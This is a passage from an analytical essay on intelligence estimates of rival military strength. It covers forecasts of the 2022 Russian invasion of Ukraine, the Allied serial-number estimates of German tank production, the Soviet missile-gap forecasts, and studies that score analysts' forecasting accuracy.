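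At least part of Ukrainian intelligence expected the invasion. On 20 November 2021 Kyrylo Budanov, the head of military intelligence, said publicly that Russia was preparing to attack in January or February, and that his service's view of the timing almost matched the Americans'. The commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, pressed for faster mobilisation. But an intelligence adviser close to Zelensky believed until the last moment that Putin was bluffing, and Zelensky worried that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy. The failure therefore came partly from how the leadership handled the warning and partly from the estimate of where Russia would attack.

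### What outside experts had forecast

The fullest review of the capability error is *The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024), which was written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington and covers unclassified forecasts. Cohen and O'Brien collected 181 pieces published between February 2015 and April 2022, sorted them by their claims about the Russian army, the Ukrainian army and the likely course of a war, and then discussed the results with intelligence analysts, historians and former officials at three workshops. About two-thirds of the pieces came from research institutes, including 26 from RUSI and 22 from Chatham House, both in London, and most of the rest came from newspapers and magazines.

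Reviews after the invasion found that there had been a strong consensus that Russia would win quickly. One analyst said that Russia could devastate Ukrainian forces in the east within 30 to 40 minutes, and a piece on CSIS's own website said that Russian forces would probably overrun Kyiv within hours. Hardly anyone had studied the Ukrainian army separately, and the main research institutes had published fewer than five reports on a possible war from Ukraine's point of view.

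Cohen and O'Brien attribute the error largely to how the field worked. Between 10 and 20 specialists dominated it. Most had political science degrees and had spent their careers in research institutes. They cited each other, and few knew much about Ukraine. Pentagon funding gave them little reason to play down Russia's strength. They also judged the two countries by different standards, often discussing Ukrainian corruption but rarely Russian corruption, and valuing Russia's experience in Syria while discounting what Ukraine had learned in the Donbas. The more optimistic forecasts about Ukraine often came from outsiders, such as retired officers who had helped train its army.

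The collection is useful, but Cohen and O'Brien support the finding of consensus mostly with quotations. They do not report how many of the 181 pieces forecast a quick victory, or how confidently. Both had publicly blamed the experts in 2022, well before they published the study. Since all 181 pieces concern the same war, they are closer to one test of the experts than to 181 separate tests.

Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, had already replied to those earlier criticisms. She studies the Russian military, so she too has a stake in the argument. She counts as experts only people who know Russia and its language and have a record of research on its armed forces. She describes their views as varied and fairly cautious. The Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll warned in 2016 that overestimating Russia had become the greater danger, and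 the British analyst Keir Giles wrote in 2017 that its forces were neither invincible nor still broken. Renz blames the exaggerated view of Russian strength mainly on policymakers and commentators, who had ignored Russia for years and then became alarmed.

Politics helped this picture spread. After long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, many Western officials wanted to spend more on conventional forces. Evidence of Russian strength supported their case, while cautious experts were less useful to them. Renz therefore doubts that better analysis would have changed much unless officials were also willing to use it.

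Both sides think that the West neglected Ukraine, that equipment counts are a poor guide to fighting power, and that war is hard to predict. They disagree about whether the specialists had expressed enough doubt, partly because they read different people. Some of the most extreme forecasts in the CSIS study come from news articles, which often quote unnamed analysts who may not meet Renz's definition.

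The reviewers also read the same work differently. Cohen and O'Brien cite a January 2022 article in the online magazine War on the Rocks for the claim that Russia could do almost anything militarily in Ukraine. Renz quotes the American analyst Michael Kofman, apparently from the same article, as saying that the outcome would be hard to predict beyond the initial move and that Russia had poor prospects of lasting political gains. These views are compatible, and many specialists seem to have expected Russia to win the opening campaign and then get stuck in an occupation. That forecast was cautious about the political outcome but too confident of Russian success in the first month.

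Renz goes too far when she says that none of the individual specialists she discusses confidently predicted a Russian victory within days or weeks and treats this as evidence against a consensus. One paper that Cohen and O'Brien quote stated that most assessments expected Russia to envelop Kyiv within days of an all-out assault. Her argument that war is unpredictable can also be used against the forecasts as well as in their defence. If the outcome was so uncertain, good forecasts should have given Ukraine a substantial chance of holding Kyiv, and few in the CSIS study did.

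Counting what experts predicted would settle much of this disagreement. Researchers could first list everyone who met a fixed definition of an expert, then collect everything they published between October 2021 and the day before the invasion. Two readers, without knowing who wrote each piece, could record whether its writer expected Kyiv to fall, how soon and with what confidence, and whether the writer thought Russia could hold what it took. Cohen and O'Brien would be right about the field if most specialists expected Kyiv to fall within weeks and gave little sign of doubt, while Renz would be right if most gave wide ranges. Testing Renz's claim that officials ignored the cautious work would also require knowing what those officials had read.

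The count would not show whether a better-organised field would have done better. Cohen and O'Brien recommend bringing in historians, soldiers and country specialists, recording forecasts and encouraging open disagreement. These ideas are sensible and mostly easy to adopt, but a fair test would have to compare forecasts of several wars by groups that had adopted them and groups that had not.

### Why the equipment counts misled

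In a prologue to the CSIS study, the historian Hew Strachan traces part of the mistake to *The Military Balance*, an annual reference book that lists every country's troops and weapons. The figures are useful and analysts can check them, but it is often unclear which ones to compare. The table uses figures from Strachan, from Cohen and O'Brien, and from Gustafson and colleagues.

| What is compared | Russia | Ukraine | Russian advantage |
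|---|---|---|---|
| Active troops, all services, 2020 | 900,000 | 209,000 | 4.3 to 1 |
| Russian troops near the border, Ukrainian army | 175,000 | 150,000 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Russian strike force, Ukrainian army | At most 100,000 | 150,000 | 0.7 to 1 |
| Combat aircraft | 1,857 | 160 | 11.6 to 1 |
| Troops north of Kyiv when the invasion began | – | – | 12 to 1 |

An analyst who started with the first row would expect an easy Russian victory, while one who started with the third might wonder why Russia was attacking at all. The second and third rows still overstate Russia's relative strength in one way, because they leave out Ukraine's roughly 900,000 reservists. Russia's biggest advantages on paper were in the air and north of Kyiv, yet it failed to control the air and had to retreat from Kyiv. Its local advantage in numbers helped its troops get close to the city quickly, but did not keep their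 columns supplied or protect them from ambush.

Analysts have long known that such counts are inadequate. Renz cites a 1966 paper in which Andrew Marshall warned that little can be learned about a country's "actual capabilities" from the numbers of its men and weapons. Marshall later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for about four decades. Net assessment, which Kehm had in effect asked for in the 1950s, was a response to this problem. Its practitioners also consider each side's plans, training, supplies and command, and look for where one side's strengths meet the other's weaknesses.

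Renz quotes a related warning from Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, that scholars who measure military power as a property of one army, independent of its enemy, address only half the problem. Biddle stresses how an army uses its forces, for example whether its infantry, tanks and artillery can support each other while staying under cover. The same tank column might succeed against defenders who stay on the roads and fail against small groups hiding in a forest with anti-tank missiles.

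A hypothetical calculation shows how much a forecast can depend on assumptions about Ukraine. Suppose an analyst thinks Kyiv has a 90% chance of falling within two weeks if Ukraine's government flees or collapses in the first days, and a 25% chance if the government stays. If the analyst puts the chance of flight or collapse at 60%, Kyiv's overall chance of falling is 64% (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25). If the analyst puts it at 20%, the overall chance drops to 38%, with no change in the assessment of the Russian army. Berrier's remark that his agency was focused on the Russian forces therefore partly explains the error, though it is an odd defence of it.

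American intelligence had little practice in assessing Ukraine, which was a partner. British officers who had trained Ukrainian troops had relevant evidence, but hardly anyone used it. Strachan reports that the officers' superiors treated their reports as matters of defence cooperation and did not pass them up. An agency that studies enemies and leaves assessing friends to the people who train and supply them will find it hard to produce a net assessment, however good its information is.

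Closer attention to the available evidence would not necessarily have led analysts to the right estimate. Renz points out that morale and leadership are hard to measure and change with circumstances. Poor morale did not stop Russia from reaching its goals in Crimea in 2014 or in Syria. Some of the evidence that Cohen and O'Brien say analysts overlooked was also weaker than they suggest. They attribute Russia's failure to take more of the Donbas after 2015 mainly to Ukrainian improvement, but according to one of their own sources, Russia was not seeking a military victory there. If so, the front might not have moved even if the Ukrainian army had improved very little.

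Analysts could still have asked narrower questions, such as how many days of fuel the northern columns carried or whether Russian pilots had ever attacked working air defences. Russia's combat record in Syria was poor evidence on the second question, because its pilots had little experience against serious defences. The answers would not have settled who would win, but a few unfavourable to Russia should have made a three-day victory look less likely.

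After the invasion, some analysts said in their defence that they could not have foreseen how much American intelligence would help Ukraine. Cohen and O'Brien reject this, since the warnings were public and the analysts did not change their forecasts. Jones's monograph gives the excuse a little more support, describing a partnership that began soon after 2014, in which the CIA trained Ukrainian officers and built 12 secret forward bases near the Russian border. It also credits American intelligence with helping Ukraine's forces in combat. Outside analysts could not have known about most of this, but CIA officials did, so the excuse is much stronger for the analysts than for the agencies.

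### Whether the error delayed arms for Ukraine

Cohen and O'Brien argue that pessimism reduced military aid before the invasion and made governments slower to send advanced weapons after it. They do show that experts argued against sending arms. In January 2022 an article in *Foreign Policy* argued that Western weapons would make no difference, because Russia was too strong and Ukraine would have no time to learn to use them. An analyst told a British parliamentary committee that Ukraine would lose a conventional fight even with very capable weapons.

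It is harder to show that governments acted on this advice. Senator King implied that a better estimate would have brought more aid sooner, but Renz says this is difficult to verify afterwards. By contrast, Gustafson and colleagues find that the correct warning strengthened the case in Washington for sending arms and the case in London for sending NLAWs, light anti-tank missiles that proved very useful.

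Governments had other reasons to hesitate. One of Biden's main aims was to avoid a war with Russia, and his administration limited its help so that Russia could not call the United States a participant in the fighting. Fear of such a war probably explains more of the later delay than the forecasts do. By April 2022 it was clear that Ukraine had held Kyiv, yet by Jones's account the administration did not relax its limits enough to provide more sophisticated weapons until 2023. If pessimism about Ukraine had been the main obstacle, much of the hesitation should have faded by the summer of 2022. Cohen and O'Brien think the old beliefs lingered, which is possible, especially for the belief that Ukrainians could not operate complex equipment.

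The claim is most plausible for the weeks just before the invasion. If officials expected the war to last days, they had reason to send weapons that soldiers could carry and learn quickly, and to postpone anything that needed months of training. Records of the meetings between October 2021 and February 2022 could show whether officials refused particular requests because they expected a collapse, feared provoking Russia, or had nothing suitable in stock.

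Whether overestimating an enemy is safer than underestimating it, as people often argue, can depend on the decision. Overestimating Russia may have been safer for NATO governments planning to defend the Baltic states, since it could make their plans more cautious. For a government deciding whether to arm Ukraine, a worst-case view of Russia was also a reason to give up on Ukraine, and so could make the decision more reckless.

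### From one error to the opposite one

Eight years before the invasion, Western officials tended to underestimate Russia instead. In January 2014 the NATO Defense College held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?", which concluded that Russia was neither a threat nor a partner. Within weeks Russia had taken Crimea. In June a retired British general told Parliament that Russia had regained the ability to mount large conventional operations and was some years ahead of the West.

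The Russian army had not changed that much in five months. It had been reforming since 2008, so neglecting it had been a mistake, but Crimea was a poor basis for a new estimate because Ukrainian forces there had barely resisted. Either an excellent army or a mediocre one could have taken the peninsula. Dmitry Gorenburg, an American specialist, wrote in 2014 that the operation did not show whether Russian ground, air and naval forces could work together against a capable enemy. Officials should have responded to Crimea by paying more attention to Russia and raising their estimates of its special forces and its willingness to use them, but many raised their estimates of every part of the Russian military.

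Betts had described worst-case thinking as a common reaction to a traumatic surprise, and Renz thinks this happened after Crimea. Gustafson and colleagues suggest a second overcorrection, after the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021 much faster than American officials had expected. The collapse may have made analysts reluctant to be optimistic about another partner six months later. If so, Crimea made Russia look stronger in the 2022 estimate, and Afghanistan made Ukraine look weaker.

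After the retreat from Kyiv, commentators asked whether Russia was a paper tiger. Analysts risked overcorrecting for a third time, because many of Russia's failures in the spring of 2022 came from a plan that assumed little resistance, and Russia could change the plan faster than it could rebuild the army. By early 2024 Gustafson and colleagues judged that Russia had stabilised its performance, though it had not recovered the initiative. Strachan conceded that year that some of the pessimistic pre-war predictions had begun to look better. By then, judging Russia by the first month of the war meant relying on old evidence, as analysts had done in early 2022 when they judged it by Crimea and Syria.

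There is also evidence that the old error persisted. In September 2022 Ukraine's rapid advance near Kharkiv surprised American observers who had doubted that its army could manoeuvre. Cohen and O'Brien believed in 2024 that Western officials still struggled to see Russia's real weaknesses. Officials may well have overrated Russia's army in some respects while underrating its ability to adapt, so opinion may not have simply swung from overrating Russia to underrating it.

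Nobody seems to have reviewed estimates made since 2022 as Cohen and O'Brien reviewed earlier ones, so it is still unclear whether estimates have overcorrected. Jones's 2026 monograph does not address the question directly, but it raises a complication. When Biden left office in January 2025, it was uncertain whether the United States would keep supplying intelligence and whether Ukraine could fight effectively without it. Any forecast from that year about how Ukraine would do against Russia had to make an assumption about this. Anyone reviewing those forecasts will first have to find out what each forecaster assumed, and many probably did not write it down.

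## Estimates checked against later records: German tanks and Soviet missiles

Estimates of how many weapons a rival has are easier to check than forecasts of how well it will fight, provided that better records become available. During the Second World War, American economists in London estimated German tank production from serial numbers on captured equipment. German records later showed that their estimates for June 1941 and August 1942 were within about 10% of actual production, while the accepted Allied estimates were roughly five times too high. In 1960 American intelligence agencies, which had judged the timing of the Soviet missile programme fairly well, expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961, but it had four.

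### Serial numbers on captured equipment

Early in the war, Allied analysts estimated German arms production mainly by projecting pre-war output forward, using British or American experience as a guide, or by multiplying the number of German units by each unit's standard equipment. Spies and prisoners also reported on individual factories. But Ruggles and Brodie (1947) explain in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* that an analyst could find a report to support any output figure for any plant, and usually chose one that seemed reasonable.

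In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London tried a different approach, estimating German output from serial numbers, starting with tyres. British experts had collected markings from about 2,000 tyres found on crashed German aircraft and in supply dumps in North Africa. Each tyre carried its maker's name, a serial number and two letters for the month and year. The analysts worked out the letter codes (Dunlop's months spelled "Dunlop Arbeit" backwards) and then measured how far the serial numbers advanced each month. They estimated output in early 1943 at 175,500 tyres a month. The average for that year in German records was 186,100. Other Allied methods had produced estimates of 900,000 to 1,200,000.

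The analysts then gathered about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, mostly from captured log books, repair records and spare-parts lists, and a few from the tanks themselves.

### Estimating a total from a few numbers

Suppose a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the enemy captures k of them, the highest with the number m. The standard estimate of the total, N, is:

N = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

Futility Closet's *The German Tank Problem* (2016) uses the serial numbers 21, 35, 42, 60 and 89 as an example. The sample size k is 5 and the highest serial number m is 89, so the estimate is 89 × 1.2 − 1, or about 106. The total must be at least 89 and is probably higher, because five captured tanks are unlikely to include the last one made. The 84 unseen numbers below 89 are spread over five gaps, so the average gap is 16.8. If the gap above 89 is also average, the total is 105.8.

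Five serial numbers still leave a lot of uncertainty. If there were more than 160 tanks, the chance that five random ones would all be numbered 89 or lower would be less than 5%, so 89 to 160 is a reasonable range for the total. For a large fleet, the typical error falls from about 17% of the total with five captured tanks to 2% with fifty.

The formula assumes that the numbers are consecutive and start at 1, and that every number is equally likely to turn up, as Wikipedia's *German tank problem* (2024) explains. If a manufacturer leaves a fifth of its numbers unused, the estimate is 25% too high. If an army captures mostly older tanks because the newest are on another front, the estimate is too low. A government could also skip numbers to look stronger or start a second series to hide production. According to a blog post by Cook, the method backfired when the United States used it on Soviet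 bombers in the 1950s.

German manufacturers left gaps when numbering their tanks. Each type of tank had its own range of numbers, which some central authority had divided among the factories, and a new model always began in a new block of 100, even if the old block was unfinished. The analysts detected the gaps from the last two digits. If the factories had used every number, about a quarter of the captured numbers would have fallen in each quarter of a block. For the Mark II tank, 42% fell in the first quarter and 10% in the last. If the factories always used the first 25 numbers in a block, and these made up 42% of production, the factories built about 60 tanks for every 100 numbers (25/0.42). Ignoring the gaps would have made the estimate about two-thirds too high.

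After 1940 the Germans replaced manufacturers' names on tanks with three-letter codes, though one Krupp factory merely filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code in its place. They kept the serial numbers because they needed them to order spare parts and trace faults. Falsifying those numbers would have confused their own repair depots.

The analysts checked the chassis numbers against numbers on tank parts. Manufacturers numbered gearboxes in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank, so the analysts could update an estimate from a single new tank. By January 1945 they knew how many Panther tanks Germany had built in November.

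Shortly before the Normandy landings in 1944, the analysts had only two Panthers to examine. Each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of its mould. On the newer tank, the highest mould number from one company was 77. With about 20 tyres in the sample, the formula gives about 80 moulds. The analysts asked British manufacturers how many tyres a mould could produce, allowed for replacements, and concluded that Germany could build 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. It actually built 276 that month. The estimate was of capacity, so it would have overstated production if a shortage of engines or steel had slowed the tank factories.

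### How the estimates compare with German records

Ruggles and Brodie compare the results for tanks with a joint British and American estimate of 10 August 1942 and with records from the German armaments ministry. The last row, added here, averages the three months.

| Month | Serial-number estimate | Accepted Allied estimate | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | About 1,550 | 271 |
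| August 1942 | 327 | About 1,550 | 342 |
| Average of the three | 247 | About 1,370 | 245 |

Popular accounts usually state that Germany built 245 tanks a month between June 1940 and September 1942, compared with estimates of 246 from serial numbers and 1,400 from conventional intelligence. Jalopnik's *How Allied Forces Used Tank Serial Numbers To Defeat The Germans* applies the 1,400 to this whole period, while Now I Know's *Tanks for the Info* gives 255 estimated and 256 built. Ruggles and Brodie do not give these averages. They introduce their table as average monthly production for 1940–42, but it lists only three separate months. The popular figures match the averages of those three months, apart from some rounding, so they do not cover the remaining two years of the period.

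Averaging the estimates also makes the method look more precise than it was, because the errors almost cancel. The estimate for June 1940 was 47 tanks too high, an error of 39%, while the next two were too low by 27 and 15.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the conventional estimate, which dates from August 1942, because the serial-number analysts started work the following year and had more captured material. But their advantage can hardly explain a difference this large. In their first tank report, they concluded that Germany had built no more than 14,000 tanks in total, when the accepted estimate was still about 40,000.

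The method did worse for some other weapons. Estimates for assault guns (guns mounted on a tank chassis) were too low by 71% in 1942 and 62% in 1943, largely because field teams had neglected to record the markings. The analysts also had evidence from the numbers on the guns themselves, which gave the right level of production, but they did not adopt it.

The numbering system on complete V-1 flying bombs was too complicated for the small sample, so the analysts counted parts. They estimated 18,000 bombs for June and July 1944, when Germany probably completed no more than 6,000. Factories had made the parts, but a shortage of sheet metal delayed final assembly. The analysts noticed that the Germans were launching far fewer bombs than the estimate implied, but could not explain why until later. Anyone who estimates a finished product from one of its inputs, as people also do with AI chips,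 can make the same mistake.

V-2 rocket production was easier to estimate because the Germans numbered finished rockets in one simple series. The first estimate missed more than 1,200 rockets, mostly experimental models with their own series. The next four estimates were all within 17% of the correct figure, and two were exactly right.

### Dating the Soviet missile programme

In March 1957 the American agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an intercontinental missile. They still judged, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* (1957), that one could be ready for use in 1960–61 and that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite in 1957. Both dates were right. The Soviet Union tested a long-range missile on 21 August 1957, launched Sputnik on 4 October, and had four missile launchers in service by mid-1960.

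The test and the satellite led the agencies to predict an earlier date. In December, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) estimated that the Soviet Union would have up to ten missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The next estimate moved this to 1959, and in November 1959 the agencies settled on 1 January 1960, which was wrong by at most about six months. The March 1957 forecast, made when the agencies knew least, was more accurate than the two that followed. That may have been partly luck, but the agencies also seem to have inferred too much about Soviet haste from a few spectacular launches.

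They dated the programme fairly well in the end because the United States could monitor nearly all successful test flights, and a missile needs a series of these before it enters service. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet tests by mid-1959. When it met that August, it found there had been only 25 and concluded that the pace was "deliberate". The tests also showed the missile's range and probable accuracy, but not how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

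### How capacity became a forecast

In December 1957 the agencies had no direct evidence of mass production and did not know which factories the programme used. They chose a force of 500 missiles, a figure they described as "selected arbitrarily", and asked whether the Soviet economy could afford it. They imagined production rising to 40 missiles a month, with the missiles based on trains or at 50 fixed sites, at a cost of 2.2 to 3.5 billion dollars. They concluded that this was well within Soviet means, and that the Soviet Union could probably have 500 missiles two or at most three years after the first ten.

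This was a statement about capacity, but readers could combine it with the estimate's opening judgment to get a forecast. That judgment was that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" capability as rapidly as possible, and a footnote defined "substantial" as 500 missiles.

The 1958 estimate, available as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, repeated the figure of 500 missiles but moved the date back to 1961 or 1962. It clearly warned that the figure measured capacity, not what the Soviet Union needed or would have. But the warning was in a footnote, and in 1959 the Secretary of Defense told senators that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

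In February 1960 the agencies made their first forecast of missiles on launchers. Its conclusions, available as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, show that the agencies calculated how many missiles Soviet planners would want in order to threaten American bomber bases, then assumed that the Soviets would stop short of an all-out effort. Parkinson and Potter (1975) add in the CIA history *Closing the Missile Gap* that the low end of the forecast range corresponded to the output of one factory and the high end to that of two. The table uses their figures.

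| Date | Launchers in service | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The numbers of launchers in service come from later American analysis, which is weaker evidence than the German records, but an error in that analysis could not account for how wrong the forecast for 1961 was. The forecast was too high by a factor of at least 35, even though every agency had agreed on a range that was supposed to express the uncertainty.

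### Looking for the missing launchers

The analysts spent much of 1960 looking for the launchers. A working group examined about 95 suspected locations and could confirm only one, the test range. The analysts estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and they could not explain why they saw so few signs of such an effort.

In a 1968 paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz wrote that the estimators had decided that an absence of firm evidence could not be taken as an absence of launchers. They were right, because American spy planes had never photographed large parts of the Soviet Union, but finding nothing was still evidence about the size of the force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that photographs cover a fifth of the area where launch sites could be, and that sites are scattered independently.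 The chance of missing every site is 64% if there are two and about 1% if there are twenty, so finding none is about 55 times as likely with the smaller programme. Real sites would not have been scattered independently, and the Soviets would have tried to hide them, so the true factor was probably much smaller, but the lack of sightings should still have shifted the forecast towards a small force.

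The agencies began to lower their estimates. By May 1961 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 50 to 100 missiles on launchers by the middle of the year, down from the 150 it had forecast in 1960.

Better evidence arrived over about a year. American satellites returned their first usable film in August 1960 and photographed a missile site that December. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing about his missiles. In June and July the satellites photographed two launch complexes. The agencies sharply reduced their estimate that September in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Parkinson and Potter give the new figure as 10 to 25 launchers, which was still somewhat high.

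The same new information strongly supported the existing estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. The agencies had therefore not exaggerated every part of Soviet missile strength.

### What the Soviet Union chose to build

Stoertz concluded that some time in 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy their first intercontinental missile only in small numbers and wait for a better one. The first missile was a good rocket and went on to launch Soviet spacecraft, but it was a poor weapon because it was large, needed an enormous amount of support equipment, and used very cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. Its successor was smaller and used fuel that crews could store.

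The American analysts took continued testing of the first missile as evidence that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely. But the Soviets had reason to keep testing even if they planned only a handful of launchers, because their space programme used the same rocket. The tests strongly suggested that the missile worked, but analysts could infer little from them about how many the Soviets would build.

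Nobody ever tested the claim that the Soviet Union could have built 500 missiles by 1961 or 1962, and it may have been right. The agencies wrongly assumed that a government with the capacity and a strong motive to build the missiles would build them. They misjudged a Soviet decision in 1958, which led them to misjudge Soviet capability in 1961.

Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of the missiles, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. A government with few missiles had at least as much reason to make the claim as one with many, so the analysts should have given it very little weight.

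In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief proposed that the estimate give two numbers, the largest force the Soviet Union could have and the force it probably had. This would have helped in 1957 too, because readers could have asked what evidence supported the second number and learned that there was hardly any.

Analysts were under pressure to provide a number anyway. In a draft note from February 1961 in the same CIA collection, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board responsible for the estimates, wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so fragmentary that his colleagues would have preferred to make no numerical estimate. They felt that the threat from the missile was too great to omit one. A much wider range would have been better, because it would have given planners something to use without implying knowledge the agencies lacked.

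### The services' stake in the numbers

The armed services had their own interests in the estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force operated the American bombers and long-range land-based missiles, and a large Soviet force was an argument for buying more of both. The Army and the Navy competed with it for money. In the estimate of August 1960, the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the CIA's director favoured 400, and the Army and the Navy predicted 200. The estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

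The Army and the Navy came closest, correctly estimating in June 1961 that the Soviets had "a few" missiles, while the Air Force estimated at least 120. But low estimates also served the Army's and Navy's own interests, so their accuracy does not show that they were less biased.

The services' interests can't explain most of the error either. The CIA did not buy missiles, yet in 1960 its forecast of 150 Soviet missiles by mid-1961 was closer to the Air Force's 200 than to the Army and Navy's 50. The Air Force had also explained its reasoning. It believed that the Soviet Union wanted decisive military superiority, not just deterrence, and that American intelligence was missing much of the deployment. These were reasonable hypotheses in early 1960, although the Air Force at first withheld its long list of suspected launch sites from the committee that was supposed to check them.

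The best evidence of bias is that the Air Force changed its forecast so little when the evidence improved. In February 1960 it predicted 880 Soviet launchers for mid-1964. In June 1961 it predicted 850, and it dissented again in September. In the 1963 estimate, which the State Department has published, the agencies expected 205 to 235. The Air Force had been right to expect an early Chinese nuclear test, but a reader should have given less weight to its estimates of Soviet missiles.

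### Why the serial numbers came closer

The serial numbers on captured tanks and gearboxes rose with German production, so they would have been much higher if Germany had been building 1,500 tanks a month. The missile analysts worked mostly from test flights, speeches and calculations of what Soviet industry could produce, and much of this evidence would have looked the same whether the Soviet Union was going to deploy four missiles or 200.

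The economists also had an easier problem. They were mostly estimating what Germany had already built, and they had thousands of pieces of captured equipment to work from. The missile analysts had to predict a force one to three years ahead, without any captured missiles. Serial numbers could not have shown how many tanks Germany would decide to build two years later.

The type of evidence seems to have mattered more than the analysts' skill, because both groups did better or worse as their evidence changed. The economists made a large error when they inferred finished V-1s from parts. The missile analysts came much closer once they had photographs of launch sites. In an annex to the June 1961 estimate, the CIA (1961) wrote that its current estimates of Soviet bombers rested mainly on good information about production and military units, while its missile estimates relied much more on indirect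 evidence and ideas about Soviet planning.

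## Forecasting records and experiments with analysts

Most of the estimates described so far are famous because part of them went badly wrong, so they can't show how often intelligence services misjudge a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two services each write 1,000 estimates, and that one gets 5% wrong and the other 30%. A history of ten failures would look much the same for either service. It also wouldn't show whether a particular habit causes failure, because it would leave out the analysts who had the same habit and were right. To learn how often services err and which habits are to blame, researchers have to score large sets of judgements, including unremarkable ones.

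Abbot Smith, who worked on the CIA's National Intelligence Estimates, once tried to measure their accuracy and gave up. He explains why in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, an article he wrote after a senator attacked the agencies' record in August 1969. Since 1950 the estimates had contained at least 25,000 judgements, most of them too easy to deserve credit. Many others were impossible to check, often because they described what would happen if the United States did something it never did. Some were partly right. If analysts predict 500 missiles and the rival builds 510, the error is probably negligible, but Smith could not say how large the difference must be before the estimate counts as wrong. Senior readers judged the whole output by the two or three estimates that mattered to them, and commented mostly on the failures.

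### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

Forecasts are easier to score if each gives a probability for an event that clearly happens or doesn't. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an analyst makes ten forecasts and eight of the events happen. If she gave each an 80% chance, her score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.16. She scores 0.20 whether she gave each 100% or 60%, so the measure penalises overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size equally. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

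Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. An analyst who knows only that 60% of such events happen can give every one of them 60%. She will be perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts won't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. The Brier score combines the two:

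Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

The uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and it is greatest when they happen half the time.

### The Canadian record

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa made in their normal work between 2005 and 2011. The analysts wrote a probability next to each forecast in internal drafts, but not in the finished reports. Two experts from outside the analysts' division recorded what had happened, and agreed on 90% of a sample of 50 forecasts that both checked.

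The analysts did very well, with 94% of their forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Their Brier score was 0.074 (0.240 for uncertainty, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for calibration error). The square root of the calibration error is about 0.127, so their stated probabilities were typically about 13 percentage points from the true frequencies. Most of this error was underconfidence, and it was larger for harder forecasts and for those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts become more cautious when they have to defend their judgements to sceptical managers and officials.

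They could reduce the typical error to under 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%. They chose this correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Changing 90% to 100% could also be dangerous, because an official told that an event is certain has no reason to prepare for anything else.

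The sample is a better guide to how well these analysts judged events than to how well they judged capabilities. Mandel and Barnes started with 3,881 judgements. They excluded from scoring the quarter that explained past or present events and another 15% that were conditional. About 16% of the remaining forecasts used words like "could" or "might" that were too vague to score. Of the forecasts with numerical probabilities, about a fifth had unclear outcomes. Adding either of these last two groups back, with middling values, made the score only slightly worse.

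The missing conditional judgements are a bigger problem. As Kehm argued, a capability holds only for stated circumstances, so a judgement of how well an army would fight is usually conditional. One forecast that Mandel and Barnes print gives a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months. That forecast concerns intent and timing, so an analyst could get it right without knowing much about either army.

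A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 were clear enough to score. To score them, the researchers converted words such as "likely" into numbers. The forecasts were again accurate and underconfident, and the researchers found no evidence that the accuracy was mainly due to easy topics.

Some American forecasting records are also good, but less consistent. Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80% of those he could test were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. China's test came in the more accurate period, but a government can correctly judge that a rival wants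 a bomb and still be wrong about where it will get the uranium.

### Overconfident officials

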